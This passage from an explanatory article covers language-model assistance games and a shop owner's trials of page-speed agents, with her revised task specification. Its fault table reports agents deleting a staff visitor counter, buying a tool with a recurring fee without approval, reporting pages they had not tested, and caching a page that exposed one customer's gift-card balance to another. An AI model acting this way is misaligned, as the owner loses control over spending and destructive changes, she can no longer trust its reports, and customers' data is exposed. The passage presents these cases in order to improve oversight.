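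The shop's owner can use the idea without the mathematics by telling her agents which pages her trial covered. This gives an agent a reason to be careful with kinds of pages she has never tried, although the agent may not be careful even then.

### Assistance games with language models

Recent work with language-model agents seems to use the cooperative game more than inverse reward design. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the assumption that the person has one fixed goal from a known list. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and then rule out dairy. Their agent keeps a plain-language list of possible goals, and after each exchange it adds and removes goals and ranks the rest. It matched simulated users' wishes better than agents that didn't track goals explicitly. A person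 can also read and correct the list, so the shop's owner could find a misunderstanding before it reaches a page.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to ask the user a question or act. The agent writes down several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much they would improve its work. It asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

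In another test, where users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, the agent often concluded that asking first had no advantage over answering and being corrected. The shop's test copy is similar because the owner can undo an edit in seconds. Language models played the users in both papers, and real customers or owners may be less consistent.

### The specification before and after

Before the trial, the owner had combined her outcome, limits and facts into one text, shortened here:

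> I want faster pages because customers on phones give up before they reach the checkout. On a mid-range phone, every page customers can reach should show its main photo and working buttons within two seconds in at least four of five loads. Prices, the checkout, reviews, videos and size guides should stay as they are, and photos should stay as sharp. Nothing else that customers use should get worse. Work only on the test copy. Spend no more than $2,000 in total. Ask me before you buy anything over $200 or remove a script whose purpose you can't work out. Don't publish, open the pricing system, or contact customers or suppliers. Take the most visited slow page that nobody has claimed. Test every page before you report it. If you can't fix a page, tell me why and move on.

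Her three rounds, with five, 50 and 200 agents, turned up six faults:

| Fault | Agents | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted the visitor counter | 5 | Missing outcome | She protects what staff use as well |
| An agent bought a tool with a monthly fee | 5 | Missing limit | Agents ask before buying anything that renews |
| An agent spent a day on the winter range | 5 | Missing fact | She gives the date it goes off sale |
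| An agent reported pages it hadn't tested | 5 | Model error | The harness runs the test before it accepts a page |
| A stored gift-card page showed one test customer's balance to another | 50 | Missing limit | Agents don't store personal pages, and she lists what the trials covered |
| Agents pushed each other's pages out of the fast memory | 200 | Missing outcome | She times all the pages together |

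The revised text reads:

> I want faster pages because customers on phones give up before they reach the checkout. When I time the whole site on a mid-range phone under normal traffic, every page customers can reach should show its main photo and working buttons within two seconds in at least four of five loads. Don't change prices, the checkout, reviews, videos or size guides, and keep photos as sharp as they are now. Nothing else that customers or staff use should get worse. Work only on the test copy, and spend no more than $2,000 in all. Ask me before you buy anything that costs over $200 or renews, or remove a script whose purpose you can't work out. Don't store copies of pages that show a customer's own data. Don't publish, open the pricing system, or contact customers or suppliers. The winter range goes off sale on 12 March, so leave its pages alone. I have tried these instructions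 on product pages, blog posts and gift cards, but not on the wholesale pages. If a wholesale page works differently, leave it and ask me. Take the most visited slow page that nobody has claimed. The system tests every page before it accepts your report. If you can't fix a page, tell me why and move on.
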